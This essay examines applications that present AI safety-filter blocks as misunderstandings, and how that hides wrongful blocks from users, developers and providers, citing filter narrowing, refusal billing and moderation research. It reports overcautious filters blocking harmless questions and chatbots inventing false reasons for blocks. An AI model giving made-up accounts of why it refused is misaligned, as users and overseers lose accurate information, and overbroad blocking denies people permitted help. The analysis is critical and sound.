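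If the people who read "I didn't understand" were happier, secured their accounts just as often and didn't mind learning the truth, the practical case against that message would be weak, and its critics would have to rely on the argument that it is dishonest. If they were happier at first but left more accounts open to the stranger, companies that choose messages by satisfaction ratings would be choosing badly. And if the honest notice worked no better than "I can't help with that", developers would have little practical reason to mention the filter in cases like this one.

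Silent fallback would need a separate trial, because its users still get an answer. Researchers could have programmers use an editor that sometimes switches to a weaker model, with or without a label, and measure the quality of their code and their trust in the editor.

Participants in either trial would have to agree in advance that the researchers might mislead them, and the researchers would have to tell them the truth at the end. A hosting company couldn't fairly test the false messages on real customers, because some of them might actually have an intruder in their accounts. But it could show each customer one of the two true messages at random, with a link to the support desk, and count how many people reached the desk.

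## How a false explanation distorts complaints and the correction of filters

Providers find some of their filters' mistakes through their own tests, but they also rely on reports from users. When the filter runs behind someone else's application, the end user has to notice that a filter stopped a harmless question and complain to the developer. The developer then has to recognise that the complaint is about a block and pass it to the provider, which adjusts the classifier. If the application says "I didn't understand", the user probably won't notice the block, and the provider may never receive a report.

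### How Anthropic narrowed its biology filter

Anthropic deliberately launched Fable 5 with a classifier that blocked almost all questions about biology, and it expected many false positives. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how the company later narrowed the filter. Over several weeks, it rewrote the classifier's rules about which content to allow, with advice from internal and external experts. It then prepared new training data, retrained the classifier and checked that it still caught harmful requests. In Anthropic's tests, the number of biology questions sent to a fallback model fell by about 85 percent.

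Users of Anthropic's own apps could see these switches and complained about them publicly. Some said harmless requests had stopped their sessions partway through a task (Constantin, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). Developers complained too. Joseph Perla, whose company routes requests between models, said his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interventions. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), which quotes him, adds that some users may now get roughly 60 percent fewer cybersecurity interventions per session.

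Anthropic doesn't say how much the complaints contributed to the narrowing of the biology filter. It knew from the start that the filter was too broad, so it would probably have narrowed it anyway. But on its help page, Anthropic asks users to report mistaken blocks because the reports help it improve the filters. Such reports are probably most useful for mistakes the provider wouldn't have predicted, such as the Azure filter's block on a query for a gas detection tube.

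### Where the disguise interrupts a report

If the hosting customer complains at all, she'll write something like "Your bot can't understand a simple question." A support agent files this as a comprehension fault, and an engineer adds her question to the bot's list of prepared topics. The bot can now answer it without calling the model, so the problem seems fixed. But the model's provider never hears that its filter blocked the question by mistake, and the filter may still block the same question in other companies' applications.

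Even a customer who suspected a filter would have trouble reporting it. OpenAI asks for the exact safety message, the model, the date and time, and the request ID if available. The customer knows only the date and time. The developer may have the rest, but only if its software saved it.

A developer who recognises a block can investigate it. In May 2026, a developer posted a question on Microsoft's forum about a voice assistant that answered patients' questions about vaccines. Rota (2026), in *Azure OpenAI content_filter 400 errors blocking safe vaccine misinformation correction*, reported that "Are vaccines safe?" worked normally. But when a patient said they had heard that vaccines cause autism and asked whether this was true, Azure's filter returned an error and the application's fallback routine took over. Rota found the same pattern in several healthcare bots.

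Rota doesn't say what the patients heard. If the assistant claimed not to understand, a worried parent might have noticed that it answered every question about vaccines except the one about autism, and concluded that the health service was avoiding the subject.

A volunteer moderator advised Rota to save the request ID, model version, time, exact question and full filter results, and to send them to Microsoft in a false-positive report. None of the patients could have put that report together.

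### Sixty identical messages

Presenting a safety block as confusion makes two kinds of failure look the same. Suppose the hosting company's bot receives 1,000 messages a day, each from a different user. It misunderstands 40, and the filter blocks another 20, of which 12 are harmless. All 60 users see "I didn't understand", and one in ten complains.

| What really happened | Users who see the message | Expected complaints | How the company files them |
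|---|---|---|---|
| The bot misunderstood | 40 | 4 | Comprehension fault |
| The filter correctly blocked a harmful request | 8 | 0.8 | Comprehension fault |
| The filter wrongly blocked a harmless request | 12 | 1.2 | Comprehension fault |
| Total | 60 | 6 | Comprehension fault |

The chance that any one of these messages hides a block is 20 in 60, or one in three. The company receives about six complaints a day. Only about one concerns a wrongful block, and the company can't tell which one from the complaints alone.

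Suppose instead that the 20 blocked users see "An automatic safety filter stopped this answer. It sometimes stops harmless questions." If one in ten still complains, the company gets the same six complaints a day, but about two of them mention the filter. Over 100 days, it would receive about 200 complaints about the filter, 120 of them justified. With the false explanation, its staff would have to search through 600 complaints to find the same 120.

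The complaint rate would probably change. Some people would complain more because they knew their question was harmless, while others might feel accused and say nothing. But even if wrongly blocked users complained only half as often, the company would have 60 justified complaints and would know where to look for them.

Disguising blocks as misunderstandings also makes it harder to judge improvements to the bot. Suppose the company's engineers halve the number of real misunderstandings, from 40 to 20 a day, while the filter still blocks 20 user messages a day. The bot's message now appears 40 times a day instead of 60, so their chart shows a fall of only a third. If the filter also became stricter and blocked 40 user messages a day, the chart wouldn't show any improvement.

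Filters sometimes become stricter. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* acknowledges that a new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. After such a change, a developer whose application disguises blocks as confusion might see a sudden rise in "I didn't understand" replies and look for a bug in their own latest update.

Repeated failures can help a company find disguised blocks. Suppose a bot shows the same error message for 40 real misunderstandings and 20 blocks, and each time users reword their questions, half of the misunderstandings clear up but only a tenth of the blocks do. After one rewording, 20 misunderstandings and 18 blocks remain, so blocks cause 47 percent of the remaining failures. After a second rewording, they cause about 62 percent. The company could therefore start by checking conversations in which the bot failed three times in a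 row.

### What the developer's monitoring misses

Many companies monitor their software by tracking the share of requests that fail, but Anthropic's refusals arrive as successful responses. Suppose the hosting company's system sends an alert when more than 2 percent of requests fail, and server faults normally cause 5 of the 1,000 daily requests to fail. If a change to the filter raises the number of refusals from 20 to 200 a day, the bot refuses a fifth of requests, but the recorded failure rate stays at 0.5 percent and the system sends no alert.

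Repeated attempts also distort the figures. If the software keeps the blocked message in the conversation, which Anthropic warns against, one wrongful block can lead to five or six more. A company that reads only its chat records may think the customer explains herself badly, while one that counts refusals may overestimate how many people the filter affects.

Counting affected conversations is more accurate. This also helps with AI agents, which can split a task across several model calls and receive several refusals for one user request.

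### What repeated attempts can cost

Anthropic also charges developers for some refusals. It charges for a refusal that arrives before any output if the category is `bio`, `frontier_llm` or `reasoning_extraction`, to discourage large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards. If the classifier stops an answer partway through, Anthropic charges for the request and the text already written.

If a biology tutor's bot tells a student to rephrase a blocked question and she tries three more times, the developer may pay for four refusals, though the amount is probably small. The hosting company pays nothing for its `cyber` refusals, but they still count towards its rate limits, which cap how much it can use the model in a given period. On a busy day, one customer's useless rewordings could leave less capacity for everyone else.

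OpenAI's sanctions can be more serious. If an organisation's requests to GPT-5 repeatedly reach a high risk level, OpenAI returns an error and emails a warning. If the requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days, the whole organisation loses access to the model. OpenAI can instead block a single end user, but it "cannot currently unblock an individual identifier".

Suspensions under OpenAI's cybersecurity checks are temporary. OpenAI says an organisation can contact support if it thinks its suspension is a mistake and needs access back before the seven-day period ends.

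OpenAI's guides don't give the thresholds. One customer rewording her question probably wouldn't reach them, but a large application that asks every blocked user to rephrase might. If its developer thinks the bot just misunderstands users, the warning email may come as a surprise and leave a week or less to find the cause.

An end user is in a worse position to appeal. OpenAI promises in *Our commitment to community safety* to review appeals against its enforcement decisions. But even if the hosting company's customer learned of such a decision, she may have no OpenAI account, and she has never seen the identifier that the hosting company attached to her messages.

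### Complaints about 14 AI tools

Honest notices don't guarantee that complaints will work. The University of Chicago study *I Cannot Write This Because It Violates Our Content Policy* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examined the moderation policies of 14 tools for generating text or images, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Midjourney. Only five clearly explained how to appeal, and most of those appeals were for restricted accounts, not for a single blocked request. Only three mentioned a way to give feedback on a questionable block. The image generator DreamStudio simply suggested that dissatisfied users try a different prompt.

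The researchers also collected 1,123 Reddit posts about moderation in creative work with six of these tools, and analysed a random sample of 130, along with 3,839 comments. Users often praised the filters for stopping pornography, scams and hate speech, but also described harmless requests that failed, vague refusals and slow appeals. One person waited five months to get an account back. Another knew how to contact support but thought it took too much effort.

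Many users came up with *folk theories*, informal explanations they drew from their own experience of how a system works. One guessed that ChatGPT was stricter with people who had tried to break its rules before. Others thought certain words were banned, such as "headshot", which can mean a portrait or a shooting. A user who doesn't know the real rule may keep changing words to find the trigger, and one user complained about having to redo a message ten times.

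Some of the tools gave false explanations themselves. Users of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini asked why their requests had been blocked and got answers that made no sense. One ChatGPT user realised that the model had no information about the real reason and was generating a made-up one from the prompt. Developers therefore can't make a block transparent by asking the model to explain it, unless they give the model the filter's actual result.

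The study has limits as evidence about disguised blocks. Gao and colleagues collected the policies and posts in late 2024, and people who post on Reddit aren't typical users. The researchers also found the posts by searching for words such as "censor", "filter", "block" and "refuse". Someone who believed a bot had misunderstood her would probably use none of these, so the search would have missed posts about the most successfully disguised blocks.

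### What explanations do on social media

Researchers have studied explanations on social media for longer. Jhaver, Appling and colleagues (2019), in *Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?*, found that Reddit users who received an explanation for a removed post were more likely to consider the removal fair and to post again. In the same study, 37 percent of participants didn't understand why their post had been removed.

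A second study, *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?* (Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert, 2019), used a sample of 32 million Reddit posts to link explanations with later posts and removals. According to the summary in *Bystanders of Online Moderation* (2023), people who received explanations tended to improve their posting in that community.

More recent evidence is mixed. Zhou, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Who, Why, and How*, analysed 11.8 million moderation events on Reddit. Users were more likely to keep posting without repeated violations after messages from bots than after messages from human moderators. Longer explanations reduced resistance in routine cases but could backfire after serious violations. The researchers point out that users who keep posting after an explanation may have either accepted the rules or learned to get around them. Moderators didn't choose messages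 at random, so differences between communities or violations may explain some of these results.

These findings apply only partly to AI applications. Reddit users usually learn from an explanation which rule they broke, whereas a wrongly blocked customer hasn't broken one. She has no behaviour to correct, but an explanation helps her stop rewording her request and look for help. The Reddit studies do support the more general point that people use an explanation to decide what to do next.

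Research on hidden moderation is closer to the problem of disguised blocks. *Shadowbanning* means hiding a person's posts from others without telling that person. Reddit has a forum where users can check whether they have been shadowbanned. *The Design and Operation of Digital Platform under Sociotechnical Folk Theories* (Suchow, Burton and Ashrafimoghari, 2023) reports 94,173 such checks over ten years, and in 96.6 percent of them the user wasn't shadowbanned. Some had mistaken technical glitches for bans.

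With disguised blocks, people make the opposite mistake and take a restriction for a glitch. Both mistakes happen because a restriction and a glitch can look the same to the user. The Reddit figure covers only people who were suspicious enough to check, so it leaves out shadowbanned users who never suspected anything.

Social media users who suspect a shadowban have ways to test for it. In a survey cited by *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok* (2026), 44 percent of users who diagnosed their own shadowban relied on a drop in engagement, and 42 percent checked from a second account. A chatbot user has no engagement figures to check, and a second account would usually hit the same filter.

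Someone with access to many conversations is better placed to detect a false explanation. When Twitter blamed hidden limits on a bug, *Setting the Record Straighter on Shadow Banning* (2020) checked whether the affected users were spread evenly, as they would be with a random fault, and found them in groups instead. A hosting company could run a similar check on its bot. Real misunderstandings should be most common when messages are vague or badly spelled, so if "I didn't understand" often follows clear questions about passwords and logins, a filter is a likely cause.

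### Recording blocks without telling users

A developer could reply that it doesn't need honest messages to correct the filter. It can record every refusal internally, with the provider's category, and keep showing users "I didn't understand". In the invented example, the company would then know there were exactly 20 blocks a day, rather than guessing from six complaints. Its staff could read the blocked messages and report obvious mistakes, such as the blocking of the customer's question about logins.

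Such a log is a good answer to the counting problem, and every developer should keep one whatever its users see. But it records only what the filter stopped, not which requests were harmless, and that is often unclear from the text. A user who asks, "How do I get into a hosting account if I don't have the password?" may be a thief, or she may be trying to keep her late father's business website online. She knows which, but she has no reason to explain it to a bot that seems to have misunderstood her.

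If she knew about the block, she could tell the company about her father and offer proof. A thief could invent the same story, so the company would still have to check. But the provider would learn from a report like hers about a harmless use it may not have considered. When Anthropic rewrote its biology rules, it had to describe harmless uses in detail, and such descriptions are most useful for unclear requests.

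Suppose that reviewers can recognise 7 of the 12 wrongful blocks each day from the text alone, while the other 5 look much like the 8 correct blocks. Over 100 days, that leaves 500 unclear cases. If users were told about the blocks and one in ten of the users in these cases explained what they wanted, the company would have about 50 useful explanations. If the blocks were disguised as confusion or error, it would probably have none.

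Internal review also requires someone to read customers' messages, which may contain private details about their health or money. Some companies do not store these messages. A user who reports a block can decide what to share. If the bot gives her a reference number with an honest refusal, the company can match her explanation to the provider's record without searching through everyone else's conversations.
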